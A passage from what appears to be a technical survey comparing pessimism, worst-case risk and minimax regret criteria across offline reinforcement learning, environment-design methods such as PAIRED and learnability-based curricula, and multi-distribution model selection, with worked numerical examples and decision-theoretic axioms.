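Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, argue that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. They prove that, however returns are estimated, the regret of choosing the policy with the highest estimate is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if at least one good policy is not underestimated by much. The second is the largest overestimate of any policy, so overestimating a single bad policy can make the bound large.

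Suppose the data determine the best policy's return to within 0.05, but the error for some other policy could be as large as 0.5. If a method uses ordinary estimates, the bound on its regret is $0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55$. If it subtracts the full margin of error from each estimate, the bound is $2 \times 0.05 = 0.10$. Buckman and colleagues also argue that real problems are close to the worst case for ordinary estimates. Most policies are bad and the data contain little information about most of them, so a method that uses ordinary estimates will probably overrate some bad policy and choose it.

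Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, questioned whether pessimism is special. They studied bandits, which are problems with several actions and no states. Their rules choose the action with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average recorded reward of action $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of times the records contain it. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic, and zero makes it neutral. They proved that all of these rules, within a suitable range of $\alpha$, have the smallest possible worst-case regret up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. The action with the fewest records determines the rate for all of them.

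The example with A and B shows why such a result cannot distinguish the rules. The pessimist chooses A, whose largest regret is 0.6, and the optimist chooses B, whose largest regret is 0.4. The difference matters to a patient, but an analysis that ignores constant factors treats the two numbers as equal.

The rules do differ on individual problems. Pessimism does well if the records contain plenty of data on at least one good action. Optimism does well if they contain plenty of data on every action worse than some good one, because it can then rule those out. Xiao and colleagues point out that the condition for pessimism is usually easier to meet. Suppose there are ten actions, and the records contain plenty of data on five chosen at random and one observation of each of the others. Pessimism then has the lower regret bound in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions, the guarantee drops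 to half. Their 2021 simulations showed the same trend in actual regret, and pessimism had the lower regret on nearly all problems with many actions.

They also proved that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule with near-minimal worst-case regret, there are problems where another such rule does better by an arbitrarily large factor. Pessimism has an advantage only if regret is divided by a measure of each problem's difficulty, defined as how hard it is to estimate the best action's reward once you know which action is best. On this weighted criterion, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, but the neutral and optimistic rules are not.

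The weighting reduces the penalty for large regrets when the records contain little about the best action, which is where pessimism fails. Choosing it, like choosing the divisors for excess risk, means judging which errors should count. That judgment is reasonable if we can't expect any method to find a treatment that doctors hardly ever tried, but less so if the analysis is meant to find neglected treatments.

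Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) reply that the dispute mixes two goals, maximizing return and minimizing regret. When a learner can keep experimenting, both goals lead to the same policy, because the learner eventually finds out which environment is real. With fixed data it may never find out, and then the policy with the best worst-case return differs from the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Neither goal is better in general. Xiao and colleagues tested rules that are pessimistic about return but scored them by regret, so Bhardwaj and colleagues are not surprised that pessimism had no special advantage.

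The example with A and B supports this reply, since pessimism selects the action with the larger worst-case regret. But the same objection applies to the case for pessimism, because Buckman and colleagues also score their methods by regret. Their bound shows that pessimism keeps regret small when the data cover a good policy, but not that it minimizes the largest regret when the data don't cover one.

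Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022) take a middle position in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*. Their learner chooses an action in each round but sees only the reward of an action chosen by someone else. With slightly pessimistic estimates, their bound on cumulative regret relative to a fixed action $a$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p_a}$, where $p_a$ is how often the other person chooses that action. Without pessimism, the standard bound depends on the rarest action. If the other person chooses one action half the time and the rarest action 1% of the time, the pessimistic bound relative to the common action is about a seventh of the standard one, apart from constant factors. Gabbianelli and colleagues say that this does not settle the debate, but that pessimism remains an effective way to get guarantees against policies that the data cover well.

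*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) considers policies that decide which measurement to take next, such as which medical test to order. The paper's estimate of a policy's value is too low by exactly the uncertainty due to limited data. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate causes regret only when the best policy has more of this uncertainty than the chosen one, which happens when the best policy relies on states that are rare in the data.

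Another option is to average over the possible environments. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the regret of a policy that maximizes average return under a probability distribution over environments, updated with the data. If every payment from 0 to 1 is equally likely for B, the average payment is 0.5, so this approach would pick B. The choice depends on the initial probabilities, which someone using a worst-case criterion was unwilling to specify.

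### Maximizing the gain over a baseline

Bhardwaj and colleagues' method, ARMOR, maximizes the worst-case gain over a reference policy. It treats as possible every environment in its model class that fits the records almost as well as the best-fitting one. Training is a game in which one player looks for the possible environment where the reference policy beats the current policy by the most, and the other improves the current policy in that environment.

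If the set contains the real environment and the method can represent the reference policy, the learned policy is never worse than the reference. The reference has a gain of zero over itself in every environment, so the policy with the highest worst-case gain has a gain of at least zero in every environment in the set, including the real one. This holds even if the records contain nothing about the actions the reference policy takes. If the records do cover the reference policy and the width of the set is well chosen, the learned policy also does as well as any other policy the records cover, up to an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ records.

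Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate how ARMOR differs from ordinary pessimism with a row of five cells. The learner starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The data contain only moves to the left, but the reference policy always moves right. A pessimistic method goes left and gets the known 0.1. ARMOR copies the reference, because the reward at the right end might be large, and going left would then do much worse than the reference. If the right end gave no reward, copying the reference would lose the 0.1, so ARMOR's guarantee is only as good as the reference policy.

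In 2023, ARMOR was tested on 14 datasets of simulated movement and robot-hand tasks. The reference policy imitated an expert and often took actions that the data did not contain. ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets and clearly better on five. "No worse" meant that the confidence intervals overlapped, a lenient test when results vary a lot between runs. However, offline learning without the reference did worse than the reference on 12 of the 14, so having a good reference helped considerably.

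With a reference policy that imitates the recorded behavior, ARMOR was competitive with standard offline methods on most datasets. With medium-quality data, it scored 90.7 on a two-legged walking task, compared with 86.9 for a method called RAMBO, but only 54.2 on a running task, compared with RAMBO's 77.6. These scores come from a practical version that solves the game only approximately. If the player that chooses the environment chooses badly, the guarantee no longer holds.

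ARMOR cannot improve a policy repeatedly. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that if a policy is optimal in any one of the possible environments, no other policy is guaranteed to improve on it. For example, no policy is guaranteed to improve on always playing B, which is optimal if B's reward is 1. They also found that ARMOR cannot improve on the policies that maximize worst-case return or minimize worst-case regret.

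### Why the largest regret is hard to compute

Computing a policy's worst-case return only requires finding the environment where it does worst. If the uncertainty about each state and action is separate from the rest, this can be done one step at a time, working backward from future returns. When the uncertainties are linked, even worst-case return is generally NP-hard to compute, as Li, Kuhn and Sutter note.

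Regret is harder because changing the environment changes both the policy's return and the best achievable return. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) proves that determining whether a given policy exceeds a regret limit in some environment is NP-hard, even with separate uncertainties. Checking only the extreme values of the uncertain probabilities can miss the largest regret. In one of the paper's examples with three states, this check finds a largest regret of 1.43, but a less extreme environment gives 1.63.

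Song and Marrero's solution is to compute an upper bound on regret. The simplest bound subtracts the policy's return in the least favorable environment from the best return in the most favorable one. This bound is safe but can greatly overstate regret. If only one action is available and its return ranges from 0 to 1 across environments, regret is always zero, but the bound is 1 because it compares two different environments. Their tighter bound cancels the reward when the best policy and the chosen policy take the same action. As with the hospitals' noise floors, the cancellation works only if both terms refer to the same source.

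The method uses these bounds to list acceptable treatments for each state, which gives doctors a choice. It guarantees that any sequence of choices from the lists stays within the regret limit. In a study of high blood pressure, the possible environments were different forecasts of each patient's blood pressure and cholesterol. The model population represented about 32 million adults with more than one permissible treatment. With a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health, the method could offer alternatives to 93.6% of them. When it ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, its lists met the limit for only 0.2%. These results come from a simulation, so they show that the guarantee is achievable on a large scale, but not that patients would live longer.

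For small problems, the rule that minimizes the largest regret can be approximated numerically. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) does this with another repeated game, between a treatment rule and an opponent who chooses the true success rates. One set of tests had a known treatment and two new ones, with 40 observations of each new one. The largest regret was already below 0.025 after the first round. This is far smaller than the 0.24 for A and B because the trial data cover both new treatments, leaving only sampling error.

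### Rewards learned from preferences

Sometimes the records contain people's preferences instead of rewards. A common model assumes that the probability of preferring behavior 1 to behavior 2 in the same situation is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their rewards. If 73% of people prefer behavior 1, the difference is about 1. The rewards could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100, because adding the same constant to both leaves every preference unchanged.

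The comparisons don't determine the level of reward in each situation, so worst-case return has no definite value until someone fixes that level by convention, and the convention can affect which policy has the best worst case. Gain over a baseline and regret are both differences between two returns in the same environment, so the unknown level cancels.

Suppose many comparisons show that behavior X is worth 1 more than the baseline. People have rarely judged behavior Y, which could be worth anything from 2 less than the baseline to 3 more. The worst-case gain is 1 for X and −2 for Y. The largest regret is 2 for X, 3 for Y, and 1.2 for a policy that chooses Y 40% of the time and X otherwise. None of these numbers depend on the baseline's reward. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, ARMOR can also use learned rewards, because its argument does not require knowing the true reward function.

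## Training agents across many environments

Unlike a learner with a fixed set of records, a learner with a simulator can practice in any number of environments, but someone has to choose them. The aim is usually a single policy that works in all of them, such as one that can reach the goal of any maze. The environments play the same role here as hospitals do for a learner with fixed records.

An unsolvable maze is like a hospital with noisy data. If walls surround the goal, every policy has a return of 0. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and we compare two policies on a solvable maze and an unsolvable one.

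| Policy | Return, solvable maze | Return, unsolvable maze | Worst-case return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incompetent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two policies have the same worst-case return because neither can score above 0 in the unsolvable maze. Their worst-case regret differs because no policy could do better in that maze, so both have zero regret there and the comparison depends on the other mazes.

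Worst-case return can even favor the worse policy. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two environments, where success is impossible in the second. One policy earns 0 in both, and another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximizing worst-case return selects the first policy, although its largest regret is 100 and the other's is 1.

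Choosing a policy by average return can also go wrong. In another of their examples, one policy earns 75 in each of five environments. Five other policies each earn 0 in one environment, a different one for each policy, and 100 in the other four. The steady policy has a lower average return than the others (75 versus 80), but its largest regret is also lower (25 versus 100).

In both examples, failures earn between −1 and 0 and successes between 75 and 100. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible therefore has a regret of at most 25, and a policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least 75. Dennis and colleagues proved more generally that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and the gap between the rewards for failure and success is wider than the range within either group, minimax regret selects a policy that does so.

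### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues developed a training method called PAIRED, which trains three programs together. A builder designs mazes, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The protagonist is the agent that people want to use afterward. Each round has four steps:

1. The builder places the starting point, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid.
2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
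3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. The difference is the estimate of the protagonist's regret.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the builder and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

An unsolvable maze gives the builder no reward, because both agents score 0. The builder gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, because agents score higher when they reach the goal faster. An antagonist that uses 10% of the time limit gets a return of 0.91, and one that uses 80% gets 0.28. The mazes therefore tend to start easy and become harder as the protagonist improves.

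Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist minimizes the largest regret if training reaches an equilibrium where the protagonist cannot do better by changing its policy, and the builder and the antagonist cannot do better even by changing together. If each could change only on its own, a builder that makes only unsolvable mazes and two agents that never move would also be in equilibrium. Training is not guaranteed to reach any equilibrium.

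In the 2020 tests, the trained agents had to solve human-designed mazes they had never seen. The table shows the success rates in the two hardest mazes, each based on 50 attempts.

| Test maze | Trained on random mazes | Trained on worst-case return | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

In a second test, the builder applied forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. A builder trained to minimize the robot's return made the task impossible once it could apply its full force, and the return fell to zero. PAIRED's builder kept the task feasible.

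### Estimating regret

The accuracy of PAIRED's estimate depends on how well its antagonist performs. If neither agent can solve a hard maze, the estimate is zero, as it would be for an unsolvable one. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the antagonist can have nothing to learn from, which makes the estimate poor. Training a near-optimal agent for every environment would solve this, but it would take a lot of computation.

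Many later methods have no trained builder. Prioritized level replay (2021) generates random mazes, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL (2022) also makes small random edits to the stored mazes. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues write in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) that replay methods generally outperform trained builders.

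Replay methods estimate regret from the agent's own attempts. One common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, is the agent's highest return so far in a maze minus its predicted return. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which an attempt goes better than predicted.

The next table compares true regret with three possible scores. Reaching the goal is worth 1, however long it takes, and $p$ is the agent's success rate.

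| Maze | True regret | Highest return so far minus average return | $1-p$ | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solvable but never solved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The score based on the highest return so far does not identify the maze with the most regret. The score $1-p$ does, but it is equally high for unsolvable mazes because it sets the best achievable return to 1 for every maze. This is the same mistake as using the same noise floor for every hospital.

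*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked the common estimates of regret on 2,500 layouts of a simulated robot navigation task, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, although true regret falls as the agent succeeds more often. Positive value loss varied so much that it often favored layouts the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicted its own return poorly because it could see so little of its surroundings.

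They also trained an agent with the score $1-p$ on solvable layouts only, where the score is close to true regret. This agent was among the most robust in the study. The same score did badly when they allowed unsolvable layouts, because it favored those layouts. So the problem was with the regret estimates, and knowing which layouts were solvable was enough to fix it.

Knowing this is often impossible, so Rutherford and colleagues proposed the score $p(1-p)$, which they call learnability. The factor $1-p$ is the room for improvement, and $p$ is the chance that the agent earns a reward it can learn from. In 2024, training on the layouts with the highest learnability beat replay methods on four tasks, including on each agent's own worst solvable layouts. The score needs no reference level, but measuring $p$ takes extra attempts, and the score applies only to tasks that an agent either solves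 or fails. It also rates solvable mazes as zero if the agent never solves them.

Some recent papers replace regret, while others try to estimate it better. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead. *PACE* (2026) argues that regret measures what an agent could gain in principle, not what it can learn at its current stage, so maximizing regret tends to produce environments that are too hard.

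Mead and colleagues instead propose a new estimate based on points where an attempt went wrong. They study mazes, a few of which require the agent to find a key before it can reach the goal. Suppose an agent expects a return of 0.3 at the start, reaches a place from which it expects 0.9, and then wanders off. If these expectations are correct and the maze has no randomness, a better policy could have earned at least 0.9, so the regret is at least 0.6.

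In their tests, this estimate outperformed the older ones. It worked best, especially in large mazes, with a builder that adds each part of the maze as the agent sees it. But an unsolvable maze would get a high score if the agent were too optimistic about it, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. This again excludes solvable mazes that the agent can't solve yet.

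### Regret that cannot be removed

Even a perfect estimate of regret can misdirect training if the agent cannot tell some environments apart. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent earns 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. Guessing at random earns 0 on average in each maze, while the best policy for that maze earns 1, so guessing has a regret of 1 in each. No policy can have a lower regret in both.

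Suppose the builder can also make ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, so a builder that maximizes regret ends up making only T-mazes, and the agent stops improving. Under the minimax regret criterion, an agent that guesses in T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze is as good as one that guesses in T-mazes and solves every ordinary maze, because both have a maximum regret of 1.

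The same could happen with hospitals. A model that uses only the blood test cannot bring the larger of its excesses at hospitals A and B below 2.25. If a third hospital's patients had recognizably different test results, the model's excess there could be anything up to 2.25 without affecting the criterion.

Beukman and colleagues propose to break such ties in stages:

1. Find a policy that minimizes the largest regret, and note which environments the builder uses.
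2. Fix the policy's behavior in every situation that can arise when it acts in those environments.
3. Minimize the largest regret over the remaining environments by changing the behavior in all other situations.
4. Repeat until no environments remain.

A proof shows that the final policy still minimizes the largest regret, and that no stage raises the largest regret over the remaining environments. In the T-maze example, the agent first learns to guess and then learns to solve the ordinary mazes.

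Their 2024 experiments included a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The reward is 1 for pulling the correct lever and -1 for pulling any other. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are 10 and -10. Guessing then has a regret of about 19.7, and no policy can get a lower regret for every possible answer. When the answer is visible, regret is at most 2. Under ordinary regret-based training, the agent therefore practiced almost entirely with hidden answers, and it did badly even when it could see the correct lever. With the staged method, the agent always pulled the correct lever when it could see it.

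Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to show the problem, which they say has rarely been serious in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well everywhere. Another is that poor regret estimates may hide the problem, in which case better estimates would make it more common. The staged method also requires knowing which situations can arise in each environment, and this is often impractical outside simple simulations.

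### Goals that match only during training

Regret may also help with goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead.

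Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce it. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the same mouse could get almost no return.

Minimax regret rules this out in theory. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that has a regret of at most 0.01 in each maze, and therefore on any mixture of mazes. This guarantee holds only if training finds such a policy, and keeping regret that low in every maze is much harder than keeping it that low on average. The guarantee also assumes that the builder can find the mazes with the most regret and that the reward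 is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in rare cases.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see everything. If the possible environments include T-mazes, an agent could fail every ordinary maze and still satisfy the guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest addressing this with a staged refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues.

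They tested the idea in three simulated mazes:

- **Cheese in the corner:** in the rare training mazes, the cheese is somewhere else.
- **Cheese on a dish:** in the rare mazes, the cheese and the dish are in different places, and the mouse may go to the dish.
- **Keys and chests:** the mouse uses keys to open chests for a reward. Most training mazes have three keys and ten chests, and the rare ones have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse may collect keys it doesn't need.

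Rare mazes made up between 0.001% and 10% of the mazes in training and all of the mazes in the tests. Training on random mazes required about 10% rare mazes to prevent misgeneralization in the first and third tasks, and about 1% in the second. In the first task, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% rare mazes. ACCEL did well in all three tasks at every share tested when it used the exact regret, which the researchers computed by solving each maze.

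The results were less reliable with estimated regret. In the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL did worse than training on random mazes. It estimated regret from the highest return so far, but an agent rarely gets a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low for the mazes that mattered most.

The methods also need a way to reach the rare mazes. When training contained none, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

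The size of the advantage depends partly on the setup. In the dish task, the agent's input represented the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input represented each once, even agents trained on random mazes were fairly robust.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran the replay methods with worst-case return instead of regret, changing only the score that decides which mazes to store. In the first task, under most training mixtures, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with 7% to 18% of randomly generated ones. The agents did poorly even when the cheese was in the corner, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from. Removing unsolvable mazes would reduce this problem. It would also make worst-case return and regret more similar as criteria, since they agree when the best achievable return is the same in every maze.

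## When worst-case risk is the better criterion

Minimizing the largest excess risk can also lead to a poor choice, and Agarwal and Zhang give an example. The table presents it as a choice between three models for two clinics, North and South, with error rates as the risks. The best-in-class risks are 0 at North and 0.4 at South. (In the original, model 3 has a risk of $0.5 + \epsilon$ at North, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Here $\epsilon$ is 0.01.)

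| Model | Risk at North | Risk at South | Largest risk | Excess at North | Excess at South | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

Minimizing worst-case excess risk selects model 2, while minimizing worst-case risk selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang call "arguably the right choice". For every 100 patients at each clinic, model 3 makes one more error than model 2 at North but 50 fewer at South. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that such cases arise when the best models differ greatly between distributions, possibly because of overfitting. Model 1 looks overfitted, since it is perfect at North and always wrong at South.

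### A rejected model that changes the choice

Removing model 1 from the list raises the lowest risk at North from 0 to 0.5, which changes the excess risks. The removal should make no difference, because neither criterion selects model 1.

| Model | Excess at North | Excess at South | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The worst-case excess risk criterion now selects model 3, although models 2 and 3 make the same errors as before. Decision theorists call this dependence on irrelevant alternatives. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised it in 1954 as a serious objection to minimax regret. In practice, a company selling model 2 could win the contract by adding model 1 to the list, even though nobody would buy model 1.

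Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, write both criteria as one formula. In terms of risk, each criterion minimizes the largest value of $R_P(f) - r_P$ over the distributions $P$. The reference level $r_P$ is zero for worst-case risk, but for minimax regret it depends on which models are available. One model can therefore affect the comparison between two others only through $r_P$.

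Dependence on the list is sometimes reasonable. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives the example of a dinner guest who would leave the last apple in the basket but take one if there were two. The second apple affects the guest's decision even if the guest never takes it. Model 1 is similarly informative, because its perfect record at North shows that better predictions are possible there. That remains true if the clinics drop model 1 because of its price, so to use the information consistently, they should keep North's reference level at 0 instead of raising it to 0.5. The same paper describes a parallel choice in combining people's preferences, where one can scale each person's utilities relative to the options on the menu or to all possible options.

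If the reference level does not depend on the list of candidates, removing one model cannot change the order of the others, because each model's score depends only on its own risks and on fixed numbers. The reference level could be the noise floor, or the lowest risk in a broad class of models chosen in advance.

In the example, North's noise floor must be 0, since model 1 has zero risk there, and South's can be at most 0.4, since that is model 3's risk there. If South's floor is 0.3, model 2 has excess risks of 0.5 on North and 0.6 on South, and model 3 has 0.51 and 0.1. The criterion selects model 3, with or without model 1 on the list. It selects model 2 only if South's floor is above 0.39, which would put model 3 within 0.01 of the floor there.

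So a fixed level doesn't entirely prevent the poor choice. With a floor of 0.4 at South, the criterion still trades 50 more errors there for one fewer at North. Chernoff separately objected that a tiny advantage in one state can outweigh a large one in another. Worst-case risk has the same flaw because it too depends only on the maximum. It ranks a model with risks of 0.5 and 0.5 above one with risks of 0.51 and 0. A simple remedy for both criteria is to treat models as tied if their largest scores differ by less than, say, 0.02, and choose between them by average risk.

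Comparing the models two at a time keeps a third model from affecting the result, but it can lead to a cycle. Suppose models A, B and C have risks of (0, 0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0) at three clinics. Between A and B, the lower risks are 0, 0 and 0.1, so the largest excess is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, and A wins. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A. A hospital that compared its current model with one rival at a time could keep switching forever. Fixed reference levels prevent this because they give each model a single score.

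### What each rule gives up

Choosing between the two criteria also involves choosing between axioms. Puppe and Schlag (2007), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, extend Milnor's results and show exactly where the two criteria differ. Both rank all the options consistently, ignore the labels of the distributions, and prefer an option that is better on every distribution. Listing a distribution twice changes neither criterion's ranking. The criteria differ on two further axioms.

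Adding an option never changes how worst-case risk ranks the existing ones. Minimax regret guarantees this only if, on every distribution, some existing option does at least as well as the new one. Model 1 fails this condition because it is the best model at North.

The other axiom concerns what Chernoff called inevitable risk, the part of the risk that the choice cannot influence. As with bonus invariance, inevitable risk can change the ranking by worst-case risk but not the ranking by minimax regret. Worst-case risk is sure to give the same ranking only if the inevitable risk is equal on every distribution. Puppe and Schlag proved that, given the shared axioms, each rule is the only one that satisfies its own pair of conditions. Anyone who wants the stronger version of both conditions must therefore give up one of the shared axioms.

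The next table adds two rules, one that minimizes the largest excess over the noise floor and one that minimizes the average risk with equal weights. "Extra noise" means the same increase in every model's risk on one distribution.

| Requirement | Worst-case risk | Excess over best-in-class risk | Excess over noise floor | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a rejected model never changes the choice | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
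| Extra noise never changes the choice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two models rank equally if they differ only by swapping their risks on two distributions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listing a distribution twice never changes the choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model that is better on one distribution and equal on the others always ranks higher | No | No | No | Yes |

Subtracting the noise floor satisfies the requirements about rejected models and extra noise, but it does not treat distributions as interchangeable. Suppose the floors are 0 and 0.1, and two models have risks of (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3). Their largest excesses are 0.3 and 0.2, so the rule ranks the second model higher, while the other three rules rank the two equally. This seems a minor drawback, because there is little reason to treat two distributions as interchangeable once we know that one is noisier.

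No rule can satisfy everything in the table. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proved that the requirements other than the one about extra noise are incompatible if the ranking is also transitive. (Gustafsson requires adding or removing any option to leave the ranking of the others unchanged, which is slightly stronger than the table's condition on rejected models.) In terms of risk, the proof runs as follows:

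1. Models with risks of (1, 2) and (2, 1) rank equally, because swapping the distributions turns one into the other.
2. Listing the second distribution twice gives (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 1), which must still rank equally.
3. Now add a model with risks of (1, 1, 2). It ranks equally with (2, 1, 1), because they differ only by a swap.
4. By transitivity, (1, 1, 2) therefore ranks equally with (1, 2, 2). But (1, 1, 2) is better on one distribution and equal on the others, so it should rank higher.

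Violating one of these requirements is therefore not enough to disqualify a rule. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, reached a similar conclusion using a list of eight desirable properties. None of the common criteria satisfies all eight, although an iterated version of minimax regret does for some decision problems.

Some of the failures matter little in practice. With equal weights, splitting a hospital into two departments makes its patients count double, but weighting by the number of patients avoids this. The failure in the last row affects only ties, which people can break by discarding any model that is worse than another on at least one distribution and better on none.

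The axioms support worst-case risk least when noise levels differ most. Suppose hospital B's noise variance were 11 instead of 9, and the model could predict any number from 20 to 23. Its risk would be between 1 and 10 at hospital A and between 11 and 20 at hospital B, so worst-case risk would depend only on B. Puppe and Schlag show that when the possible outcomes in different states do not overlap, Milnor's axioms for worst-case payoff also permit a rule that leaves out the bad states, in this case B. The only axiom that compares outcomes across states is the one about swapping them, and it has no effect if no outcome is possible in both. The axioms for minimax regret also permit more than one rule here.

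In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) interprets the dependence on irrelevant alternatives as a sign of ambiguity, meaning that a person cannot settle on one set of probabilities. This fits the mathematics, since reference levels cancel when comparing averages with fixed weights, so the dependence arises only when the weights are not fixed.

Both worst-case rules have another weakness, which Lim and Park call dynamic inconsistency. A rule that is optimal before someone sees the data may prescribe an action they no longer want to take afterward. For example, a drug regulator might publish an approval rule and then reject a drug that meets it. This is a reason to be cautious about worst-case criteria in general, but it doesn't help in choosing between these two.

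### Harm that no model can avoid

A wrong diagnosis may harm a patient whether or not a better model would have been right. This suggests judging models by all their errors, not only the avoidable ones, but it does not by itself justify using worst-case risk.

Suppose a clinic tests 100 younger and 100 older patients. The best possible predictor would misdiagnose 4 of the younger patients and 27 of the older ones. The clinic can choose between two models.

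| Model | Errors, younger patients | Errors, older patients | Total errors | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 5 | 30 | 35 | 3 |
| N | 12 | 28 | 40 | 8 |

If every misdiagnosis is equally harmful, the clinic should choose M, which makes fewer errors in total. Under worst-case risk, it would choose N, which makes two fewer errors among the older patients but seven more among the younger. Anyone defending N has to argue that errors matter more in a group that already has many.

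Worst-case risk can be the better criterion when serious harm requires several errors in a row. Suppose patients take the test repeatedly, the errors are independent, and serious harm occurs only when two tests in a row are wrong. The chance of serious harm is the square of the error rate. For the 200 patients together, the expected number of serious harms is 9.25 with M and 9.28 with N, so the models are almost equal. If serious harm takes three wrong tests in a row, the expected number is 2.71 with M and 2.37 with N, so N is better. As the required number of wrong tests rises further, the ranking of models approaches the ranking by worst-case risk.

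In such cases, the noise floor no longer cancels. With two tests, raising the error rate from 4% to 7% adds 0.33 serious harms per 100 patients, while raising it from 27% to 30% adds 1.71. In 1954, Chernoff similarly questioned whether a fall in utility from 5 to 3 is as bad as a fall from 11 to 9. But if people can describe how harm depends on the error rate, minimizing expected harm is more direct than using worst-case risk as a substitute.

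The argument is stronger for safety limits. A rule that no model may misdiagnose more than 29% of any group is a limit on risk, and N meets it but M does not. If the limit were 25%, no predictor could meet it for the older patients, even with zero excess risk, so the clinic would have to refer them to a doctor or order another test. The noise floor is unavoidable only once the clinic has decided to rely on a model with these inputs, so raw risk is the right measure for deciding whether to use a model at all.

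Lei and colleagues consider worst-case return too pessimistic in many cases, but they accept that it may be reasonable for people who want protection against scenarios where every policy does badly. In experiments, minimizing raw risk can provide some of this protection. In the 2023 test on census records, for instance, group DRO did slightly better than the excess criterion on the three groups with the highest risk.

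Konti and colleagues counter that an excess risk of zero means the same thing in every group. This is a good argument for using excess risk to choose between models that are all acceptable, but it doesn't help someone decide whether any of them is acceptable.

### Noise floors that people can lower

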